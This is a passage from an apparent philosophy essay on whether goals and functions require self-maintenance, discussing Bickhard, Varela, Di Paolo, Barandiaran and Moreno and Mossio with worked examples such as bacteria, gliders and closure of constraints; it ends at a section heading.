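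The bacterium compares the sugar concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago, because it is too small to steer by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. If the level is rising, the cell becomes less likely to tumble, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it. The cell therefore drifts up the gradient, even though each tumble turns it in a more or less random direction. Bickhard simplifies this slightly when he says that the cell swims when things improve and tumbles when they don't. A real cell does some of both in either case.

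With this behaviour, the bacterium meets both clauses of the amended criterion, because it reaches its fuel by a different series of runs each time. If "different means" implies that the system changes what it does, the flame meets only the clause about self-maintenance. On a looser reading that counts the marble as plastic, the flame would meet both clauses, because it straightens up after a draught and returns to its usual size, much as the marble settles in its bowl. Bickhard's requirement of a switch excludes both the flame and the marble, because neither has an alternative to switch to.

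### From function to error

Self-maintaining processes work only under certain conditions, which Bickhard calls their dynamic presuppositions. Burning presupposes oxygen, and swimming straight on presupposes, roughly, that things are better ahead. A flame goes out when its presuppositions fail. But when a system selects one process over another, Bickhard thinks the selection adds an implicit claim that the surroundings suit the selected process, and this claim can be false.

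He applies this to a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly. Many theories hold that a pattern in the frog's nervous system represents the fly because it corresponds to the fly. Bickhard objects that such a representation could never be wrong, because it would exist only when the correspondence did, and then it would be correct. On his own view, the pattern indicates only that the frog is in a situation where it can flick its tongue and eat. That indication can be true, false, or absent.

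The word "presupposition" isn't enough to support either move in this argument. A key also works only if the right lock is in front of it, but a key in the wrong door hasn't made a false claim. Bickhard would answer that the key selects nothing, but a thermostat does. If someone puts a candle under its sensor, the thermostat leaves the heating off in a cold room, and by the same reasoning it has made a false claim about the room. So either selection is enough for error, and thermostats make errors of their own, or selection has to be combined with something else.

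One candidate is that the mistake harms the system. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't take up. The switch works normally, but the swim brings no food, and a cell that kept this up would starve. Another candidate, which Bickhard stresses, is that the system can detect the mistake. A frog that snaps at a pellet doesn't get the result it had indicated, and it can try something else or learn from the failure. The bacterium's switch works by what Bickhard calls "simple triggering", in which one condition sets off swimming and another sets off tumbling. Nothing in the switch registers that the expected food never came, so the bacterium can make harmful mistakes that it can't detect.

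### Where goals enter

In the 1993 paper, Bickhard introduces goals after function and before error, and he assumes them instead of deriving them. In his example, a subsystem interacts with its environment, which determines whether it ends up in state A or state B. The system has two strategies for reaching a goal, with state A triggering strategy 120 and state B triggering strategy 137. This arrangement implies that environments that produce state A suit strategy 120. If strategy 120 fails in such an environment, the failure is a counterexample, which the system can detect internally and respond to.

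The goal in this example is a condition that keeps the system switching between strategies until something satisfies it. A thermostat's setting works in much the same way. Bickhard says that his framework relies on ideas from cybernetics, and he notes that without a goal the system would have no internal criterion of error. But this means he derives function from self-maintenance, takes goals from elsewhere, and uses both to explain error. In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, he no longer introduces a goal explicitly, and he treats the problem of motivation as one of selecting actions. This still leaves open why a system that doesn't maintain itself could not also make goal-directed selections.

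The self-maintenance condition follows from this only with a further premise, that a system's own goals must be connected in the right way to its functions. If each goal has to serve a function, and functions are contributions to persistence, the content reading follows. Only the bearer reading follows if the machinery that sets goals has to contribute to persistence but a particular goal need not. An animal could then use machinery that usually keeps it alive to pursue something that does it no good. Bickhard's derivation doesn't determine which version of the premise to adopt.

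Borrowing goals from cybernetics also fits badly with his later work. Christensen and Bickhard repeat the complaint that cybernetics explained goal-directed behaviour by feedback and then explained feedback by regulation towards goals. They think their own account, based on autonomy (a system generating the conditions for its own existence), escapes this circle. Autonomy combines processes that do work with the cohesion of the whole system, and each can occur without the other. A rock, for example, is cohesive but does no work to stay so. This shows that the definition isn't circular, but it doesn't explain why cohesion should be the standard by which the work succeeds or fails, and much of the later criticism has been about that.

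### The lion without ancestors

The leading rival to this account is the etiological account, developed by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping it. Bickhard considers a lion that forms by chance from molecules in the air and matches a lion in the zoo molecule for molecule. On Millikan's account, the new lion's heart has no function, even though it pumps as well as the zoo lion's heart, which does have one, because the new lion has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this result for accidental doubles.

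Bickhard thinks this is fatal to the etiological account. The past affects what happens next only through the present state of things, and the two lions are in the same state, so they will behave the same way in the same circumstances. Only one of them has etiological functions, but this makes no difference to what either does. Functions on this account are therefore *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have no effects.

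Christensen and Bickhard note that defenders of the etiological account can reply that selection is a causal process, that it explains why lions have hearts, and that scientists often appeal to distant causes. They accept appeals to distant causes, but object to the idea that having a function *consists* in having a certain history, since the history adds nothing to what the heart can now do.

A defender of the etiological account could accept even that. Sunburn is defined partly by its cause, exposure to the sun. A lamp might leave someone's skin in exactly the same state, but calling a burn sunburn still explains how the skin got that way, even if that history has no further effect on the skin. An etiological function likewise explains how the heart came to be there. It is also unclear whether Bickhard's functions have any additional causal effects. The heart's contractions would move the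 blood whether or not contributing to persistence is the right definition of a function. Christensen and Bickhard concede that the charge is crucial only for people who already think that functions ought to be causal properties.

They also argue that selection presupposes norms, because it favours a mutation only if the mutation is already useful. This is less convincing, since a defender can replace "useful" with "leads to more offspring", which describes a causal relation. Their practical examples are better. The etiological account, as they describe it, treats mild short-sightedness and heart failure alike, as failures to do what selection favoured. Tracing which processes depend on which explains why heart failure is fatal, while a short-sighted monkey may get by on hearing and the company of others. Calf muscles help move blood out of the legs, which is why people who sit still on long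 flights can develop clots. It is hard to say whether selection favoured calf muscles for this, but they certainly contribute to circulation.

The etiological account deals better with parts that have stopped working. A failed kidney contributes nothing, so it *serves* no function, but it still seems to *have* one. Bickhard proposes that a part has a function when other processes in the system presuppose that it will do certain things, and he refers readers to his "Autonomy, Function, and Representation" (2000) for more. In the 2002 paper, he and Christensen set the question aside and allow that history may be part of the answer. This has encouraged the suspicion that their account needs history after all.

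If present organization is what counts, the chance lion would have goals as soon as it existed, and a machine that maintained itself could have them even if somebody had designed it.

### Robots that can be wrong

In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard argued that moderately complex robots naturally have representations of their own, not just states that mean something to their designers. Such a robot acts on its surroundings, and the results affect what it senses next. It can therefore indicate in advance which internal state an action should lead to and check whether that state occurs. Bickhard describes how a programmer could do this with two pointers, one to the subroutine that carries out the action and the other to a memory location that should contain a 1 if the action turns out as indicated. Neither pointer has to represent anything beforehand. If the 1 doesn't appear, the anticipation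 was false, and the robot can detect this itself.

He denied the same status to programs that only manipulate symbols and to neural networks that only sort inputs. Such a network separates classes of patterns, but someone outside it has to judge whether it sorted them correctly. Both lack a loop from action back to input, so by this argument a network that acted and checked the results against what it had anticipated would qualify. *Robots and Representations* does not require the robot to maintain itself.

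Bickhard's later statements are stricter. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, again based the norms of both function and representation on thermodynamics. In an interview, Singularity Weblog's *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, he said that robots "as we currently conceive them, aren't far from equilibrium", because they have a battery that runs down. He concluded that computers and robots would never be able to maintain themselves. If representation is a kind of function, and only self-maintaining systems have functions of their own, the robot with two pointers has no representations of its own after all. It can detect its mistakes but loses nothing by them, which is the reverse of the bacterium. The frog can detect its mistakes and also loses something by them, so it doesn't help to decide which kind of error matters.

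Bickhard's remark about batteries is slightly wrong as physics, because a charged battery is not at equilibrium. He presumably meant that a robot doesn't depend on its charge to exist. A robot with a flat battery can work again after a year on a shelf, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down. But a robot that stops work to recharge before its battery runs out does switch between activities in a way that keeps it running. Whether it maintains *itself* depends on whether "itself" refers to the machine or to the running. Bickhard can't easily insist that it refers to the machine, because in his own first example the self-maintaining system is the burning, not the candle.

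## From self-production to purpose in Varela, Di Paolo and Barandiaran

Francisco Varela had written with Maturana in 1973 that living systems are purposeless. By the 1990s he thought that even a bacterium has purposes, although he still defined autopoiesis in nearly the same words. He often used the example of a bacterium feeding on sugar. A chemist can describe sugar, its gradient in water and its passage through a cell membrane without mentioning food. In a 1991 paper, Varela argued that sugar becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going. He called sugar's meaning as food, which it has only in relation to the bacterium, a "surplus of signification".

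Weber and Varela (2002) gave the fullest statement of his new view in *Life after Kant*, which appeared the year after Varela's death. They thought Kant had been wrong to say that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass. In their view, Jonas's philosophy and the science of autopoiesis together now filled that role, a conclusion they called "immodest". Varela had co-founded the enactive approach, a school in cognitive science which holds that living things bring forth, or "enact", a meaningful world through what they do. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* credits the 2002 paper with turning this school towards norms and values, though it finds the school's definitions of them ambiguous.

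### The argument of "Life after Kant"

Weber and Varela don't number their steps, but the argument has three:

1. By producing itself, an autopoietic system makes itself a distinct unit, and its continued self-production becomes a norm for it.
2. The system evaluates whatever it encounters by this norm.
3. A system that evaluates things in this way has a point of view.

In support of the first step, they write that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". This goes beyond the definition of autopoiesis. A network whose products regenerate it does continue, but "affirmation" implies that it somehow favours continuing. They also deny that what counts is how long something lasts. Following Jonas, they point out that if permanence were all that mattered, life need never have begun, presumably because a stone lasts longer. The organism maintains its particular identity.

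The second step depends on a distinction between an organism's environment, the physical impacts it receives, and its world, those impacts as the organism evaluates them. A stimulus enters the organism's world only by bearing on its self-production, and it enters as something to approach or avoid. Weber and Varela even hold that every contact with the world has an "existential meaning" for the organism. This is a strong form of the content reading, since it ties everything the organism cares about to its own upkeep.

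They then conclude that life is subjective "in the strong sense of the word". They admit that one could describe the loop of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do. They reply that a point of view arises at the same time as the loop, but it is hard to find a separate argument for this in the biology.

There is also a gap between the cell and larger organisms. Weber and Varela define autopoiesis for the single cell and accept that an animal isn't an autopoietic unit in the same sense. They think a many-celled organism inherits its autonomy through its nervous system, and refer readers elsewhere for the details. This may work for a dog, but it doesn't work for Kant's own example, a tree, because trees have no nervous system.

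### A norm with only two values

In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, of the University of Sussex, accepted the aim of this argument but objected to its second step. A system either has an autopoietic organization or lacks it, and the definition doesn't allow for having it more or less securely. Someone who has just fallen off a cliff is therefore exactly as autopoietic, until they land, as someone standing safely at the top. By the norm of self-production alone, nothing has gone wrong until the fall kills them, and by then they can no longer evaluate anything.

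A norm whose only values are alive and dead can't explain why more sugar is better than less, or why an injury is bad for an animal that survives it. The simulated enclosure of 1974 has the same limitation. It passes its makers' test for autopoiesis, but it doesn't evaluate anything, because nothing in it registers a gap in its wall.

Real cells do respond to getting better or worse off, as Di Paolo of course accepted. His point was that they need something besides autopoiesis to do it. He called the missing property adaptivity. It is a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to the environment so that, when its state is close enough to the limit of viability:

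1. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the limit from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on them accordingly.
2. As a result, it turns tendencies of the first kind into tendencies of the second, or at least brings them closer, so that its future states do not reach the limit while still heading outwards.

An invented example shows what this requires. Two systems each store 100 units of energy and die if the store falls to 20. Each uses 5 units a minute and normally takes in 5. Then food becomes scarce and intake drops to 1, so both stores fall by 4 units a minute. The first system is merely robust, in that it has a large store and carries on as before. The second has a switch that makes it move when its store is at 60 or less and still falling. Moving uses an extra 2 units a minute, and after three minutes the system reaches a place where it can take in 8 units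 a minute.

| Minute | Robust system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 60 | 60, starts to move |
| 13 | 48 | 42, arrives |
| 19 | 24 | 60 |
| 20 | 20, dies | 63 |

At minute 13 the adaptive system has less energy than the robust one because it used some on the journey, so comparing only their energy stores would make the wrong system look safer. The definition therefore has to allow a tendency to get worse for a while before the system reverses it, and it has to cover what the system does about its decline as well as how much energy it has left.

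Survival does not reliably distinguish the two systems either. If the shortage had ended at minute 15, the robust system would still have had 40 units and both would have survived. With a store of 1,000 units, it could have survived a four-hour shortage. It would still have responded in the same way to a fall from 60 to 56 and a rise from 56 to 60. The adaptive system responds to them differently, which gives Di Paolo the distinction between better and worse that the second step requires.

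He also thought that adaptivity gives an action distinct phases in time, an idea that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde later took up in *Defining Agency* (2009). An action begins when the system senses a negative tendency, builds as a regulating mechanism starts up, succeeds when the tendency reverses, and ends as the mechanism switches off. In the example, these phases run from minute 10 to minute 13. Autopoiesis alone has no such phases, because it simply continues until it stops.

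The arithmetic does not require a living thing, however. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low would produce the same table, except for the word "dies". Adaptivity by itself is feedback around a limit, an idea already present in cybernetics. Di Paolo added adaptivity to autopoiesis rather than replacing it, so autopoiesis still has to explain why the limit belongs to the system and not to whoever set it.

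### Precariousness and the glider

Enactive writers now usually base this explanation on precariousness, the condition of processes that would run down without the network they belong to. To find it, Di Paolo and Thompson propose in *The Enactive Approach* that an investigator study a set of processes and draw an arrow from one to another whenever stopping the first also stops the second. The investigator would draw an arrow if unplugging an air conditioner ended the regulation of a room's temperature, but not if changing the thermostat's setting only made the room regulate at a different temperature.

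A network is operationally closed, in their terms, if every process in it depends on another process in the network and also supports another. A cell's membrane keeps the catalysts close enough together for the cell's reactions to run, and those reactions make the parts that repair the membrane, so each depends on the other. These dependencies also determine where the network ends. Plants need the sun, but the sun would shine without plants, so it belongs to their environment. The investigator chooses which processes to study, but whether they form a closed network doesn't depend on the investigator.

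Di Paolo and Thompson recognize that this kind of closure is too easy to satisfy, so they add that each process must be precarious. A precarious process would stop without the network's support, whatever help it still got from outside. Every process therefore tends to run down, and the system lasts only because its processes keep delaying one another's failure.

The word covers several conditions. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate all three with a glider in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game runs on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one square further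 along the diagonal. The pattern moves although no cell does, much as an organism keeps its form while its material changes.

Randall Beer had used the glider for years as a toy model of an autopoietic system. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides the disturbances a glider can meet into those that destroy it and those it survives, and maps how it reacts to the ones it survives. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) later worked out every possible "life" of a glider on sufficiently small grids. The model is simple enough that one can check claims about fragility by hand.

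At one stage of the glider, three live cells form a row, a fourth lies above the right-hand end, and a fifth lies one row higher, above the middle. If someone switches off the fifth cell, within three steps the other four become a "beehive", a ring of six live cells that never changes. The glider as a whole is fragile, since losing one cell at the wrong moment ends it. Its processes are fragile too, because a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step.

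Thermodynamic fragility is harder to find in the Game of Life, which has no energy. On an empty, infinite grid, a glider travels forever without needing anything to sustain it. The nearest equivalent to fragility would be a version of the game in which grid cells occasionally flip at random. Only 16 of the 512 ways to fill a three-by-three block are gliders, counting every stage and direction, so random flips would destroy gliders much more often than they created them. A living cell constantly faces similar random damage and has to work against it.

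The beehive shows why the distinction matters. Each of its six cells stays live because exactly two of the others are its neighbours, so the beehive is operationally closed. Each cell would also die if the rest disappeared, so the beehive seems to meet the definition of precariousness too, even though its pattern never changes. Di Paolo and Thompson introduced precariousness to exclude just this kind of trivial closure in cellular automata. They can still exclude the beehive by requiring real, material decay, and they do describe precariousness as an unavoidable aspect of materiality, but then it is the thermodynamic kind of fragility that excludes the beehive.

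Closure among processes may still be too weak a condition for genuine goals. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, discusses the control centre that holds Britain's electricity network at 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on electricity from that network, so if it failed at its task, it would stop running once its backup generators gave out. The water cycle is also a ring of processes that depend on one another. Nave doesn't think either has its own existence as a goal. When the power fails, the centre's copper and silicon remain as they were, and it can start again when the power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, fall apart without the activity they make possible. She concludes that the dependence has to hold between a system's activity and its physical structure, which closure among processes doesn't require.

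The glider also illustrates Di Paolo's earlier point that fragility gives a system something to lose but doesn't enable it to respond to danger. The glider travels towards an obstacle exactly as it travels through empty space, and nothing in it changes until the two patterns touch.

### Three conditions on agency

Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde combined these ideas in a definition of agency. They began with the ordinary notion of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment, and drew three conditions from it. An agent must define its own individuality, be the active source of its interaction with the environment ("interactional asymmetry"), and regulate that interaction by its own norms. Their examples show that a system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

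| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bacterium is an individual because it keeps rebuilding its membrane and the reactions inside. Barandiaran and colleagues contrast this with a workplace of a desk, a lamp and a computer, which forms one system only because someone finds it useful to group them. They think most robots are individuals either because an observer groups their parts in this way or because the parts are bolted together. If every individual needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on,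 so some individuals must distinguish themselves.

Asymmetry takes more work to define. One might say that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. One might instead measure statistically which side influences the other. Compare, though, someone who dives off a cliff with someone who falls off it. After the first split second, gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, and the measurements would hardly differ. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by control over the conditions of the interaction:

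dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because each state's rate of change depends on both states. In the third equation, the agent's state changes some of these conditions, p, over a limited period T. The diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to free fall, and after that the first two equations apply. The same push a few metres back from the edge would have produced a small hop, so what someone does depends on the setting as well as on the muscles.

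A bacterium in a current is like the gliding bird. It can't stop the water from carrying it, but it can change how often it tumbles, and so which parts of the water it passes through. This is enough for asymmetry, which requires only that the agent modulate the interaction at certain times.

Normativity distinguishes the bacterium's swimming from a tremor. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of the shaking, but nothing the person needs or is trying to do regulates it. The bacterium's norm comes from the conditions it needs to go on existing. Barandiaran and colleagues infer that there is something it "ought to do", for itself and not for an observer. Most of the later critics discuss whether needing something to survive can amount to an "ought".

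Their table specifies that the bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism, which is a substantial restriction. Biologists long assumed that bacteria follow a gradient whether or not they need the food. When *E. coli* swims towards a chemical that it can't take up, its switch responds to a sign of food, not to the cell's own condition. Di Paolo and Thompson describe evidence that in some other species, a chemical that resembles a nutrient but can't be metabolized doesn't attract the cells, though it excites the same sensors. Blocking the metabolism of one nutrient stops these cells from swimming towards that nutrient but not towards others. These bacteria come closer to Di Paolo's definition, because their own condition helps control what they do.

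Matthew Egbert and colleagues modelled this link by letting a set of self-sustaining reactions control a simulated cell's movement. The cell approached resources, avoided substances that interfered with its metabolism, and stopped seeking food when it had plenty. The state of a metabolism can thus guide movement without a separate sensor for each chemical. Di Paolo and Thompson add that the model is no more an autonomous system than a model of a river is a river. In their view, a computer can simulate a system running down but can't fully reproduce precariousness.

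The full definition in *Defining Agency* requires an autonomous network of interdependent processes that changes its interaction with the environment in a way that helps to maintain some of those processes. It doesn't mention metabolism. The processes may be patterns of brain activity or even social habits, so Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Writers on AI have since applied the same conditions to language models. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes agents as things in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. By that description, the marble in its bowl has only events, laws and an equilibrium.

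López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that this family of accounts is too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also stabilize themselves. The complaint about thermostats doesn't apply to *Defining Agency* (2009), which excludes them for lack of individuality. But its definition, read literally, seems to admit flames, because a flame's heat, vapour and draught keep one another going, and "adaptive" there means only that a change contributes to maintenance. A flame isn't adaptive by Di Paolo's stricter 2005 definition, because it doesn't distinguish getting weaker from getting stronger and act on the difference.

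### Circles, arrows and the candle again

Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward make a more basic objection in *Living systems* (2015). They compare the enactive approach with Maturana's, which began from the same circular organization and found no purposes in it. An organism's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects its movements, so the process runs in a loop through the environment. Unlike an arrow, a loop has no beginning and doesn't point at anything. An observer may choose to start with the sensing and describe the organism as directed at the world outside, but the description could start anywhere in the loop, and no part of the loop is the target of the rest.

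Enactive writers reply that the organism's body selects which parts of the environment matter to it, as a bacterium's metabolism selects sugar. Villalobos and Ward argue that this kind of selection occurs everywhere. Oxygen keeps a candle burning and argon makes no difference to it, but nobody infers that the candle values oxygen. Water in a mug takes up material from tea leaves but not from the bag, and a sitter's weight shapes the fabric of a chair while their hair colour does not. Villalobos and Ward ask why circularity and selectivity should create a purpose together if neither does so alone.

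They make a similar point about self-determination. The philosopher Evan Thompson had contrasted a living cell, which determines itself, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. But on Maturana's view the structure of any system, living or not, determines how it changes, so self-determination in this sense isn't a difference between the cell and the cash machine.

This is a strong case against deriving purposes from the sensorimotor loop, as some enactive writing suggests doing. It is weaker against the argument as Di Paolo left it. The circle in that argument runs between metabolism and membrane, not through the whole environment, since the plant does not affect the sun. Adaptivity also adds a direction that a bare circle lacks. If a system responds differently to moving towards its limit than to moving away from it, something in its own workings corresponds to that direction.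 Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but set it aside without discussion.

Adaptivity, though, makes the bacterium goal-directed in the sense that Nagel and the cyberneticians had already described, and the metabolic circle connects its goal to its existence. Someone who shares Maturana's outlook can accept both facts and still deny that the sugar has any value for the cell, or that the cell has a perspective on it. Villalobos and Ward allow that enactive writers may have other grounds for claiming both.

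### What the appeal to experience can support

The other ground is Jonas's view that we can recognize need in other organisms through our own experience of being alive. In his phrase, "life can only be known by life". Weber and Varela openly rely on this view and apply it even to a bacterium that swims away from a repellent. They add that we can't deny our purposes without denying that we are sentient beings.

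Large parts of the enactive argument do not depend on Jonas's. An investigator can find out from the outside whether a system's processes depend on one another, whether they would run down in isolation, and whether the system detects its own decline and reverses it. Di Paolo and Thompson call their notion of autonomy "entirely operational" for this reason. Jonas's argument does not make these findings more secure. The findings establish that some systems pursue ends on which their own existence depends, as the amended criterion requires.

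The third step, from regulation to concern, requires more than a description of how processes affect one another, because no such description includes a point of view. Weber and Varela concede that this outside description can be complete in its own terms, so they need a reason to think there is more to the bacterium than the description captures. The only reasons they offer are Jonas's appeal and the claim that a self-produced individual is automatically a centre of sensation.

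Our experience of our own purposes is not a very good reason to attribute purposes to bacteria. People can doubt that a microbe has purposes without doubting their own or denying their own sentience. Experience also doesn't reveal which feature of a human being gives rise to purposes. A patient under general anaesthetic keeps metabolizing, healing and regulating the salt in the blood, but feels no striving. Our experience of purpose seems to depend on a working brain at least as much as on metabolism, and bacteria share only the metabolism. The appeal to experience is more persuasive for dogs, but the theory was meant to begin with the simplest cells.

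Even if the appeal succeeded, it could not establish the self-maintenance condition, which is that *only* self-maintaining systems have goals of their own. Recognizing one's own hunger in another creature may be evidence that the creature has purposes, but it is not evidence that something quite unlike us has none. To justify the "only", defenders of the condition have to show that nothing except self-maintenance can make a goal belong to the system that pursues it.

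## Moreno and Mossio's closure of constraints

If self-maintenance makes a goal a system's own, we need a way to tell systems that maintain themselves from things that merely last. Rosen gave a formal answer with his notion of closure but didn't show how to find his "efficient causes" in an actual cell. The enactive writers' criterion, a closed network of processes, also fits the water cycle. Since about 2000, another group has tried to do better using constraints, structures that channel a process while staying unchanged by it over the relevant time. Its central figures are the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, whose book *Biological Autonomy* (2015) sets out the whole view. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) trace the idea to Kant's natural purpose, whose parts produce and maintain one another, while the physics came from a puzzle about pistons.

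### Work that rebuilds its own channels

The American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, as a bacterium seems to when it swims towards sugar. In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) proposed that such a system must reproduce itself and carry out at least one cycle of thermodynamic work. He preferred the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as the constrained release of energy into a few degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, to the textbook definition of work as force acting through a distance. For example, a cylinder constrains hot gas so that it pushes a piston instead of spreading in all directions.

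The cylinder and piston are constraints, and it took work to make them and to fit one inside the other. So doing work usually takes constraints, which themselves usually take work to make. Some structures, though, form by themselves as a system falls to a lower energy.

An engine needs a factory to complete this circle, but a cell completes much of it internally. In Kauffman's example, a cell uses energy to make lipids, which then form a membrane. Two small molecules inside, A and B, can react in three ways, giving C and D, or E, or F and G. The cell also does work to link amino acids into an enzyme that speeds up only the first of these reactions, so energy is released mainly through that reaction. D then drifts to a channel in the membrane and gives up some of its energy to open it, which lets in ions that can drive further construction. *Propagating Organization*, a chapter of Kauffman's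 book *Investigations* (2000), describes a windmill that turns to face the wind and draws work from it. Unlike a cell, the windmill doesn't use that work to build its own parts, such as new sails.

Kauffman admitted that he had no mathematics for this kind of organization. Mossio and Bich add that the cycle of work and constraints does not specify how the constraints must relate to one another.

### Constraints, dependence and closure

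Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, supplied definitions. Suppose that a process turns A into B. A structure C is a constraint on the process at a time scale τ if:

1. Over τ, the process affects B differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
2. Whatever it is about C that makes this difference stays the same throughout the process, over τ.

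Blood vessels meet both conditions. Without them, oxygen could only diffuse through the body, and their shape hardly changes in the time blood takes to circulate. The time scale matters because no constraint in an organism is permanent. An enzyme changes briefly while bound to the molecule it acts on, returns to its original state when the reaction ends, and eventually breaks down. It is therefore a constraint over the time of the whole reaction, but not over much shorter or much longer times.

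By this definition, constraints add no energy to what they channel. Montévil and Mossio apply this even to the heart, which gives the blood its speed. They say the energy comes from fuel in the muscle cells, which the heartbeat uses up, and the constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns that energy into a push in the right direction. Constraints also rarely enable processes that would otherwise be impossible. A reaction that an enzyme speeds up could happen without it, but might take centuries.

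Constraints wear out, so something has to produce or repair them. A constraint C₁ acting at scale τ₁ depends on C₂ if C₂ constrains, at scale τ₂, a process that produces features C₁ needs for its role. An enzyme, for example, depends on the ribosome that assembles it and the messenger RNA that specifies its sequence, and the assembly uses up neither. The dependence is direct if C₂ constrains the last step in producing at least one of those features. The number of enzyme molecules depends directly on the messenger RNA, but their folded shape depends on it only indirectly, because other proteins act on the enzyme afterwards.

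A set of constraints is then closed, in the strict sense, if:

1. Each member depends directly on at least one other member.
2. Each member has at least one other member that depends on it, directly or indirectly.
3. The set cannot be split into two closed sets.

The definition also separates a system from its environment. A constraint belongs to the environment if it helps maintain members of the set but none of them helps maintain it, or if the set maintains it but it contributes nothing to maintaining the set.

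### An enzyme, a membrane and a transporter

An invented example shows how the definitions fit together. A cell's membrane contains two proteins: a transporter that brings in a raw material, and an enzyme that turns the raw material into lipid and releases it straight into the membrane. Both proteins fold into their working shape only as they enter the membrane. Ribosomes elsewhere in the cell supply the unfolded protein chains.

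| Constraint | What it channels | Time for one action | Time until replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transporter | Raw material from outside to inside | 0.01 seconds | 10 hours |
| Enzyme | Raw material into membrane lipid | 0.1 seconds | 5 hours |
| Membrane | Unfolded chains into working transporters and enzymes | 1 minute | 20 hours |

If enzymes break down at random after five hours on average, the chance that one breaks during a single reaction is

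1 − e^(−0.1/18,000) ≈ 0.000006,

because five hours is 18,000 seconds. For the length of a reaction, the enzyme's shape is as good as constant, so it meets the second condition on a constraint. The chance that it breaks within a day is 1 − e^(−24/5), or about 99 per cent, so the cell has to keep replacing it.

The transporter and the enzyme depend directly on the membrane, which shapes them in the last step of their production. The membrane depends directly on the enzyme, whose product joins the membrane immediately, and indirectly on the transporter, which acts a step earlier. Every member therefore depends directly on another member, and another depends on it. The set can't be split into two closed sets, because every direct dependence involves the membrane.

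If a poison stops the enzyme, almost nothing else changes in the first second. The transporters still bring in raw material and new chains still fold. But over the next day or so, the membrane loses lipids without replacing them and starts to leak, and new transporters and enzymes can no longer form. A snapshot of the cell would not show this dependence, so Montévil and Mossio describe closure over a period long enough to include the slowest constraint.

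They also point out that a closed set needs both fast and slow constraints. In the example, the membrane acts over a minute and shapes the enzyme, which acts in a tenth of a second and makes pieces of the membrane. We can see why in the case of a single ring, where each constraint depends on just one other. If we subtract each producer's time scale from that of the constraint it produces, the differences around the ring sum to zero, because each time scale is added once and subtracted once. Unless all the time scales are equal, some constraints must therefore be slower than their producers and others faster. A slow structure such as the membrane thus lasts only because something faster is constantly active.

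The three parts are not a complete system, because the ribosomes that supply the chains also need a membrane around them. Montévil and Mossio attribute closure only to the largest known set of mutually dependent constraints, which here is the whole cell. Otherwise the heart and lungs, which depend on each other, might count as a system with a goal separate from the animal's.

The thermostat in the mountain hut is not closed in this sense because its heat protects its circuits but doesn't produce them, which is also why it is not autopoietic.

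### From closure to a goal

Mossio and Bich base their argument for purpose on closure. An organism's constraints maintain one another, so its activity helps bring about the conditions it needs to exist. They call this self-determination and sum it up as "biological systems are what they do". If a system exists partly because of the effects of what it does, those effects help explain its existence. Unlike explaining a knife by its cutting, this explanation requires no maker or user, so Mossio and Bich conclude that the organism's goal is intrinsic and identify it with the organism's own conditions of existence. Each constraint's function is its contribution to the closed set. They make a further claim when they treat what the system must do to survive as a norm.

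The doubtful step is treating an effect as a goal because it explains a system's existence. García-Valdecasas uses an example to show that such an effect need not be a goal. Without hearts there would be no heart attacks, but hearts are not for having heart attacks. Mossio and Bich can reply that circulating blood helps keep hearts in existence and heart attacks don't. García-Valdecasas's underlying objection is harder to answer, because he thinks circulation is a purpose of the heart because it does the animal good, and closure is defined without reference to anyone's good.

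Mossio and Bich wanted to explain purpose in causal terms alone, so they left benefit out of the definition. In their sense, a "goal" is a condition that a system's activity helps to produce and on which that activity depends. Biologists can check whether a system has such a goal, but this notion requires less than the ordinary one. It does not require plasticity, the ability to reach an end by different means. The transporter, enzyme and membrane form a closed set although each does only one thing, and they would stop if the raw material ran out. Closure gives a precise version of the amended criterion's second clause, which requires self-maintenance, but it does not cover the first, which requires plasticity.

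### The water cycle

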